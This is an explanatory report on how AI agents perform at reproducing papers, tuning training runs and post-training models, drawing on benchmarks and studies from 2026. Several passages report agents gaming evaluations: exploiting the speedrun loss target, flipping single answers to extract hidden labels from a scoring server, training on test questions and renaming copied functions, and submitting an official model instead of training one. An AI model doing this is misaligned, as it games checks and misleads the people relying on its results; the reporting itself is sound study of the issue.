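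*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two strong models from earlier in 2026, on replication tasks with one GPU and a 60-minute limit. Both models left room for improvement, even at high effort settings. They had the most trouble with papers on language models and with recent papers in general. The researchers suspect that recent papers are harder because models have seen less written about them and their experiments are harder to scale down to a small budget. This is a problem for developers trying to catch up, who mostly want to reproduce recent work on language models.

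The largest trial so far was the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, which ended on 2 August. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to take part. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face instructed the agents to work through a paper claim by claim and publish a log of each attempt. Participants chose their own agents, and the setup commands covered Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Agents could substitute a small-scale experiment only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible.

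*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports, according to a summary, that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) had every claim reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was contradicted or in dispute, and for 242 papers independent teams reached conflicting results. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers told the judge not to trust the agents' own assessments and rechecked every claimed refutation themselves. The figures don't measure the success rate of strong agents, because people picked the papers, steered the work and often had little computing power. The conflicts between teams are perhaps the most useful finding, because they show that one careful-looking log can fall well short of settling whether a result reproduces.

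SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran a smaller audit that spent far more on each paper. Its agents checked all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI completed 105 reproductions, of which 34 confirmed more than 40% of a paper's claims and 8 confirmed more than 80%. A full reproduction cost about $8,900 for the median paper and over $100,000 for 17 papers. RECLAIM's runs cost $12 largely because each one targets the smallest experiment that will do.

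Problems in the papers caused some of the failures. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, lists missing files, broken dependencies and four papers that relied on models since withdrawn from service. One paper's selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the released model.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues found the same kind of problem without running full experiments in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their AI agent compared 87 papers with the accompanying code and reported 609 discrepancies. Machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these and judged only 1.7% to be wrong. The agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the 100 papers in the sample.

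Debugging an experiment until it matches a reported result assumes that the result is right. If the published number came from a different setting or from unreleased code, an agent can test every hypothesis and still fail to match it. Experienced researchers learn when to distrust a paper, which is also know-how. The audits suggest that agents can take over some of it, at least when they can compare the paper with code.

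### From papers to production training

When a company trains its own model, it has no published figure to check the result against, so its engineers have to judge whether the loss is falling as it should. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, from late 2021 and early 2022, shows what this involved before agents. The 33 days of training, on 992 GPUs, were spread over about two months. *OPT* reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. For each restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy.

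Sudden jumps in the loss were harder to deal with. The engineers could recover by lowering the learning rate and going back to an earlier copy of the model, but they had to choose the copy well. The jumps tended to come with a surge in the size of the final layer's outputs and a collapse in the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero. So they restarted from points at which the loss scale was still healthy and after which the outputs shrank. They also tightened the limit on the size of each update, and tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but training soon stalled. The team had to learn the restart rule during a run on nearly a thousand chips, but it takes only a sentence or two to write down, and any agent can now read it.

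OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the best figures on how well agents do this kind of work. It estimates how often agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without human help.

| Task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
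| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. An environment is a set of tasks, with a way of scoring the answers, used to train a model by reinforcement learning or to test it. A faulty environment often runs without errors but rewards the wrong behaviour, which may partly explain the low score. Monitoring is easier, since it mostly means reading logs and reporting what they contain. The 79% is hard to interpret as a measure of skill at catching faults, because most hours of most runs presumably contain none. Agents succeeded less than half as often at launching runs as at monitoring them, and launching requires getting many settings right at once.

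Between March and October, the share of tasks that AI agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that researchers still have to supervise closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

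Both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the length bands rest on estimated human effort. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had ended, and that OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. That exclusion seems reasonable, but it probably removes many of the tasks in which a silent fault would matter most. The September report also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so agents working with help succeed more often than the November figures indicate.

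According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may also have handed over different tasks as the models improved. The rise understates the agents' progress if researchers began to delegate harder problems, and overstates it if they learnt which jobs agents do well and kept the rest for themselves.

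Agents look better on benchmarks. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares 11 agents with human-built systems on six AI development tasks, using the same hardware. On inference, Claude Opus 5.5 earned $11.52 per GPU-hour and GPT-6.1 Sol earned $9.70, against $8.18 for SGLang, a human-built serving program. Four agents beat the human baseline in pretraining, and the best three roughly matched it in post-training. Yet OpenAI's agents did worst on inference code. Much of the difference is probably because a benchmark supplies a clear score and a clean starting point, while a company's serving code has to fit into a large existing system.

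In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam draws the same contrast more sharply, arguing that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. The uncertainty about the mix of tasks applies to his comparison too, but the comparison is still a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as a forecast for production work.

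OpenAI's September report contains one piece of evidence that bears directly on tacit know-how. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that picked up the questions. Collins's laser builders had to visit or telephone someone with a working laser, and OpenAI's researchers seem to need that kind of help less than they did. The evidence is partly anecdotal, and it comes from a leading developer, whose agents can presumably consult the company's own code and records. A follower can rent a capable agent, but if it is training its first model of a given size, it has few records of its own for the agent to learn from.

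## Finding settings by automated experiment

A follower without its own records can still look for good settings by running the same job many times with different values and keeping the best. Engineers did this long before research agents existed, usually by testing every combination in a grid of values. An agent can also use the result of each run to choose the next, and it can change the training code as well as the values.

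In each round of the search, the agent proposes a change, such as a higher learning rate or a new rule for updating the parameters, trains a model with it, and keeps the change if the score improves. The next round starts from the best version so far. An agent can do this without any feel for what will work, provided it can run enough trials to make up for frequent failures. If one in five of an expert's guesses improves the score, but only one in a hundred of an agent's does, the agent needs about twenty times as many trials to do as well.

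### The price of a trial

The number of trials a company can run is its available computing time divided by the time each trial uses. A company with 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) could run 1,000 trials of 10 GPU-hours each, but only 2 trials of 5,000.

If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is

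1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The agent that guesses right 1% of the time is almost certain to find a setting that works in 1,000 trials, but in two trials its chance is only 2%, compared with 36% for the expert. Know-how is therefore worth most when trials are expensive, and frontier pretraining runs are among the most expensive. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it can tell how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model.

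The loop also needs a reliable score. Two runs of the same code give slightly different losses, because training starts from random numbers. Among 1,000 changes that do nothing, the highest-scoring one will on average beat the baseline by about 3.2 times the standard deviation of this variation. An agent that keeps whatever scores highest will therefore keep changes that were only lucky. To avoid this, it has to rerun the promising ones, which takes more compute. Agents also sometimes find ways to raise the score without improving the model.

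### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Researchers usually save compute by searching for settings on a small model and then using them on the large one. This can fail because the best value of a setting often depends on the model's size. Each output of a wider network sums more terms, so the same small step in every parameter moves the output further. A learning rate that suits the small model may therefore make the large one unstable.

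Researchers have worked out rules that correct for this. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of the theory of language models, describes the best known, maximal update parametrization. It rescales the network's starting values and step sizes so that training stays stable as the model gets wider, and a learning rate tuned on a small model should then work on a large one. According to the survey, later experiments confirmed that the rule works but found that some architectures disrupt it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a method that kept models stable at depths from 8 to 20 with a learning rate carried over from a small model. Rules like these were once the private know-how of people who trained large models, but they are now published, so an agent can apply them too.

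Small models can also mislead people about what matters. Developers use scaling laws to predict how the loss will fall as a model grows, and the most common form is

L(p, d) = ε + a/pᵇ + c/dᵏ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, ε is the loss that remains however large both become, and researchers fit the constants a, b, c and k to their own runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recall in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the two most influential studies disagreed about whether parameters should grow faster than data. The developers of several early language models followed the advice to increase parameters faster, and trained their models too little as a result. Later work traced the disagreement to choices of method that affect small models most.

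Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on one of 268 million. They could see no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 it appeared but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. By the formula for repeated trials, a random search needs 37 attempts at the smaller size and 10 at the larger for a 95% chance of coming that close.

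This is fairly good news for a follower, because a search needs the most trials on small models, where each trial takes the least compute. Lourie and colleagues conclude that a configuration tuned thoroughly on a small model needs only slight adjustment on a larger one. But they also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss, and that their method applies to changes in the model, with the data held fixed. Their largest model was also tiny by current standards, about 1/650 the size of GPT-3.

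Choosing training data through small experiments looks riskier. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared dataset rankings obtained with a small model and a larger one. At standard learning rates the rankings sometimes reversed, and their correlation fell below 0.75. Batch size and other settings had much less effect than the learning rate. A follower that picked its data this way could choose the wrong mixture even if it ran every experiment correctly.

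*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that researchers have to run larger experiments to find out whether the results of small ones hold at a larger scale. Searching on small models therefore reduces the number of expensive large trials but doesn't eliminate them, and the follower still has to decide which few candidates to test at that scale.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

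The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of search by people and agents on the same problem. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. The fastest training time wins. A run now takes under a minute and a half, or about 0.2 GPU-hours, so the 10,000 GPU-hours of the earlier example would be enough for about 50,000 runs.

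In April 2026 METR published an analysis of the first 77 records, which it classified with the help of Claude Code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR rated how hard each record's idea was to think of as shallow (such as upgrading a library), moderate, deep or breakthrough. Its example of a breakthrough is Muon, a new method of updating a model's parameters, which a contributor introduced in the third record. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

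In four records, an AI agent shares credit with a person. Hiverge's agent improved the way training spreads over several chips, and agents from Intology and Aster Lab sped up low-level code that runs on the chips. Dualverse AI's agent, Station, raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate and traced their ideas to existing work.

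Four is a small sample, and METR notes that the agents' records look much like recent human ones picked at random. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the human partners steered the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing the agents used. The record also leaves out failures in general, because contestants submit only what worked.

The modest rating matters less than it might seem for a follower, whose main job is to apply what others have already worked out. According to METR, shallow and moderate changes together account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Techniques that contributors imported from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, those they adapted 3.0-fold, and those they invented 1.6-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from applying existing work.

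But the contest rewards gains on a very small model. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Muon seems to be one of these, but many of the small tricks that set speedrun records probably aren't. A follower that found hundreds of them might gain little from them on a frontier model.

### The expenditure horizon

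In July 2026 METR proposed a way to measure how far an agent's search can go before a person becomes the better buy. It calls this the expenditure horizon: the amount of spending at which an agent and a human make equal progress on the same problem. Agents tend to find easy improvements quickly and then run out, while people go on finding more at a steadier rate. If A(x) is the agent's improvement after x dollars and H(x) is the human's, the horizon is the x at which

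A(x) = H(x)

Below the horizon the agent gets further for the money, and above it the person does.

METR estimated how much human work the speedrun improvements took by interviewing two prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records, and corrected its answers upwards to match the interviews. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The human line is H(x) = x/2,500, where x is in dollars and H(x) is in percentage points.

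To test the agents, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for model fees and GPU time. The models started from record 78, set in March 2026, and worked for up to five days with 32 H100s. METR then reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizon is $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300, the price of about 1.3% of human progress.

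The result depends heavily on what human progress costs. METR considers its own estimate of that cost very uncertain, so it recalculated the horizons with lower and higher costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

All these figures are small beside the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the speedrun, and they shrink further when the quality of the agents' work is considered. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, which accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's reworking of the program that feeds data to the chips, but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some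 only exploited the loss target that ends a run, for example by freezing part of the model once the loss was almost low enough.

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The formula for repeated trials assumes a constant chance of success, but the chance falls as the agent uses up the kinds of change it tends to propose, and extra computing then adds very little. People hit a similar limit. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time across all their records.

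METR started its agents from code that people had already pushed close to the limit, which is the position of a leader. A follower starts further back, where progress is cheaper. METR estimates that a 1% gain cost only about $200 of labour over the first 18 records, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques. It also ran agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but left those runs out of its main results because the models seemed to remember later improvements. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a plan to apply known speedrun improvements, and named one. Such recall undermines a test of originality, but it would help a follower. An agent is much less likely to know settings that a leader has never published.

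### Tests on newer models without internet access

METR's results leave out the more recent Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect, which supplies computing power and trains open models, included them in a larger experiment in August 2026, with 153 runs across 18 models. The experiment used a variant called the optimizer speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the parameters, and related settings (Bakouch 2026, *the era of (auto) research*).

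In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, each agent had eight H200 chips (a successor to the H100) and no internet access. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. The agents knew only that a better method existed. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times from fixed random seeds and reach an average loss slightly below the target. The margin was wide enough that a claim would succeed by luck alone about once in a thousand tries.

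| Best run of each model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,120 | 24.6% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The spread between models is much wider than in METR's test, but the runs differ in length, and Prime Intellect continued only each model's most promising run after the first day. Two runs of the same model could be 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so small differences in the table mean little. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same budget of time, experiments or output.

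According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and the gap in their results came from how they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped a family of methods after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when the result seemed to justify it. They also retried failed ideas after the program had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had given up on.

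Many of the better runs also measured the noise themselves. Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate that was slightly too large, and 62 of about 100 runs made their own measurement. Of these, 42 discovered that the same program gives slightly different results even from the same seed, because the chips' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compared two versions on one seed could detect smaller improvements for the same money. Experienced engineers know tricks like this, and the agents found this one without anyone telling them.

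None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect is unsure whether the contest or the models explain this. Still, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of a gap that people had already closed, whereas it gained about 1.5% in METR's test, which started it near the human frontier. The two contests have different rules, but we would expect this contrast if agents were much better at catching up than at leading. Prime Intellect also cites evidence against this. In Intology's NanoGPT-Bench test, agents with about 2.7 days on eight H100s recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

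Kimi K3 came close to Opus 5 and is an open-weight model, so followers can run a search of this quality on their own machines.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In the speedruns people had set a strong record before the agents arrived. Anthropic tried a less crowded problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. It is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) measures success by the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

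(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 64.6% would have recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one at 79.4% would have recovered 0.97.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. A remote server held the correct answers and returned a score for each submission.

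If the researchers worked eight-hour days, their labour at METR's rate of $150 an hour would have cost about $16,800, nearly as much as the agents cost. The agents were well ahead on this problem at equal spending, so their expenditure horizon must have been higher than $18,000. But the researchers spent their time tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent their own, and the researchers might have done much better with more time.

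The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test itself. Some agents flipped a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and Wen and colleagues admit that they had foreseen none of these tricks.

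The methods the agents developed on a set of chat preferences had mixed results on other data. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor on code.

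When the researchers applied one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model and that a better attempt might work. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method at that scale. One trial of one method can't show whether the methods work in production, but the result fits the researchers' broader observation that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they were developed on.

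Anthropic concludes that a large volume of trials might make up for a lack of "taste", the sense of which ideas will work. The experiment gives this some support, since several directions succeeded that the researchers had expected to fail. But people supplied part of the variety by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered a little under three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for automated post-training, likewise names the diversity of the agents' ideas as the clearest remaining limit.

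A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more encouraging results on transfer. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one H200, and a run of five agents typically tested 150 to 200 methods. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On average the agents took six hours to overtake the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although each researcher had only one attempt and couldn't revise it. Using several benchmarks probably helped, since a trick that exploits one is unlikely to raise scores on the others.

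Chen and colleagues also went beyond small models by having Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the model approached the released version's scores on the ten behaviours. This is one early test on a narrow set of measures, but it is the best sign so far that agents' search can work on a frontier model when scoring is automatic and each trial requires few resources.

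## Rebuilding a training recipe without being given it

The agents that post-trained an early Opus 4.8 worked inside Anthropic, which already knew how to train the model. A follower's agents don't have that knowledge to draw on. Leading developers publish a new model's test scores and sometimes a general account of its training, but they keep the recipe (the data, the order of the stages, the rewards and the settings) secret. The follower has to find its own recipe that performs as well.

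When a paper describes a method, an agent can compare its program with the text piece by piece, as ReproAgent does. An agent rebuilding an undescribed recipe can only compare final scores, and a low score could mean a bug in a good recipe or a correct implementation of a bad one. The follower doesn't need the leader's exact recipe, though, since any recipe that reaches the same score will do. It also knows that the score is reachable, and it can use everything that other developers have published.

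### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents a base model, one test to improve its score on and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code, training data or settings. The agents could search the web and use any training method and any data except the test itself. The four base models were small, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven tests covered school and competition maths, graduate-level science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for another program).

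In one of the logged runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The untrained model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public set of coding exercises, filtered out anything that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% done and needed nine more hours. With less than four hours left in the run, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing file that had stopped the trained model from loading, and scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. An engineer who had trained a model like this before would probably have timed the first few steps and chosen a smaller dataset right away.

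Rank and colleagues compared the agents' models with the official versions, which the developers of the base models had post-trained themselves. To combine the seven tests, they gave each one a weight of

1 / (official score − base score)

where the base score is what the model gets before any post-training. A point therefore counts for more on a test where official post-training adds little. With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes is the average of the shares it closes on the seven tests. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March 2026 paper, averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones, so it closed

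(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36

or 36% of the gap.

| Average score (%) | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
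| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The second column matters most for judging the agents. Base models can often produce the right answer but in the wrong form, and a few solved examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. Adding these examples alone raised the average to 18.1%. On the six tests other than function calling, models averaged 18.9% after ten hours of post-training by Opus 4.6, the best agent, about the same as the 19.4% for untrained models with examples.

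Opus 4.6 closed 61% of the gap in science, but its score of 25.5% is about what random guessing would get.

### Why function calling went well

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, post-trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent also beat the official version of Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, 91% to 84%. Rank and colleagues count a third win, 33% to 31% for Gemma on graduate-level science, but the test has only 448 questions, so the two-point difference could easily be chance.

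Function calling suits an agent with little time for two reasons. First, the base model mainly needs to learn the right format, which it can do from examples. Public collections of function calls are easy to find, and supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) is a standard technique that agents know well. Second, the test gives an exact score within minutes, so the agent can see whether each change helped.

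A clear score isn't enough. Competition maths has one too, yet the agents barely raised scores on it, probably because a small model has to learn multi-step reasoning, which it cannot pick up from a change of format. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports the same contrast for a newer model. In two set-ups, agents running GPT-5.4 averaged 74% and 97% on function calling but only 3.3% and 1.7% on competition maths.

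Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach about 30% overall by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. To go much further, they think it would have to use reinforcement learning, train on a stronger model's outputs, or invent something new. The agents rarely tried any of this. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

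The wins on function calling were also wins by a specialized model over a general one. Google trained its official Gemma to chat, reason, write code and behave safely in many languages, whereas the agent trained its model for one test, and nobody measured which other abilities the model lost. A follower competing with a leader's general assistant needs all of these skills in one model, and training for one often harms another. Still, a company that only wants a small model for one well-defined job may already be able to leave the post-training to an agent.

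Some of the agents cheated. The public dataset behind the function-calling test has a part labelled "train" that holds the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, with three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating and gave any flagged run the base model's score. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed this check, though they admit that the check can make mistakes. Opus 4.6 was flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training one model and submitted the developer's official version instead. A follower would gain nothing from any of these runs, and without a careful check it might learn of the problem only from its customers.

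The agents also left much of their time unused, as they did in RECLAIM. Most stopped well before the ten-hour limit, and Rank and colleagues abandoned a trial with a 20-hour limit because agents often quit before the tenth hour. Within each harness, longer runs tended to score higher.

### Scores since March

The best score has risen since then. The version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML 2026 gives 27.9% for the best agent, which is 47% of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has results for newer models from November, including these for two of the base models:

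| Weighted average (%) | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 32.9 |
| GLM-5.2, in a harness called Meta-Train | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Official model | 44.8 | 46.6 |

Opus 4.8 closed about two-thirds of the gap on each base model. Its function-calling scores were fairly ordinary, at 47% and 50.5%. The improvement came from other tasks, most of all creative writing, where its models scored 37% and 47%, compared with an average of 7.8% for Opus 4.6. On one base model, its health-advice score even beat the official model's. Without function calling, Opus 4.8 would average about 30% on the first and 31% on the second, well above what the base models scored in March when given example prompts. Teaching a model to write well takes more than fixing its format, so the agents seem to have got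 better at the substance of post-training. Competition maths remained difficult, with scores of 16.7% on one model and zero on the other.

The GLM-5.2 result matters more for followers. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes it, is known for open-weight models. Its earlier GLM-5 averaged only 13.9% in the March paper, below the example prompts. The two models were tested in different harnesses, though, and the harness has a large effect on this test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. A follower may therefore get a good part of its improvement from better software around the model.

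All these PostTrainBench scores may be inflated, because agents can use the web, where discussions of what works on the benchmark have been accumulating. But according to Rank and colleagues, the agents had only ten GPU-hours, while developers spend thousands on official post-training. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from the agents' limited computing power, not from a lack of know-how.

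### Equal hardware and no internet

*Singularity-Bench* removes that difference by giving the human-built recipe the same chips and the same time as the agents. It also cuts off internet access so that agents can't look the recipe up. In the post-training task, the agent gets four GB300s (a recent Nvidia GPU) for 12 hours and has to make GLM-4.7-Flash a better coding agent using only reinforcement learning. The rules forbid supervised fine-tuning, which agents in PostTrainBench depended on.

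This requires a good deal of engineering. In each training episode, the model being trained issues commands in a sandbox, reads the results and tries again, and a program checks whether it has solved the task. The agent starts from a minimal framework and has to write the system that runs many episodes at once and updates the model from the rewards, and to divide the four chips between running episodes and training. Episodes are long, so this division largely determines how many updates fit into 12 hours. The researchers test the result on 73 tasks held out from training and on 100 software repairs of a kind the agent has never seen.

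No agent beat the human recipe here, and three roughly matched it. Another of the benchmark's tasks is to choose the training data, a choice that developers rarely disclose. The agent continues training a model with 1 billion parameters and can draw on roughly 700 billion tokens of web text, maths, code and chat, far more than it can use in the time allowed. It doesn't know which tests will decide its score, so it has to run small experiments to choose a mixture, and each experiment uses time that the main run needs. Every model then goes through the same five hours of reinforcement learning before the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 at least equalled the human baseline on all six of the benchmark's tasks, including this one, where the baseline was a published mixture.

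The other ten agents did much worse, averaging 0.60 on the benchmark's overall index against 1.25 for Opus 5.5. The best agent with an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ranked below all three that used closed models. Rebuilding a recipe therefore seems to depend heavily on having the newest agent, and for now a follower would have to rent that agent from a leader.

The human baseline is also not the best that people can do. Its developers published the post-training recipe for different chips, and the researchers adapted it to the 12-hour limit. Because the recipe is public, the agents may have learnt something like it in training. A leading developer's unpublished recipe, tuned over many months, would be harder to match.

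### When the better method is unknown

The tests so far let an agent succeed with standard techniques. But sometimes a leader is ahead because it has found a better method, and the follower sees only the result. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests this situation with five conference papers from 2025, chosen to be recent so that the models would be unlikely to know the answers. For each paper, it keeps the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison, but removes the new method. The agent is given the research goal and the older methods' scores, and has to invent something better on one GPU within 24 hours.

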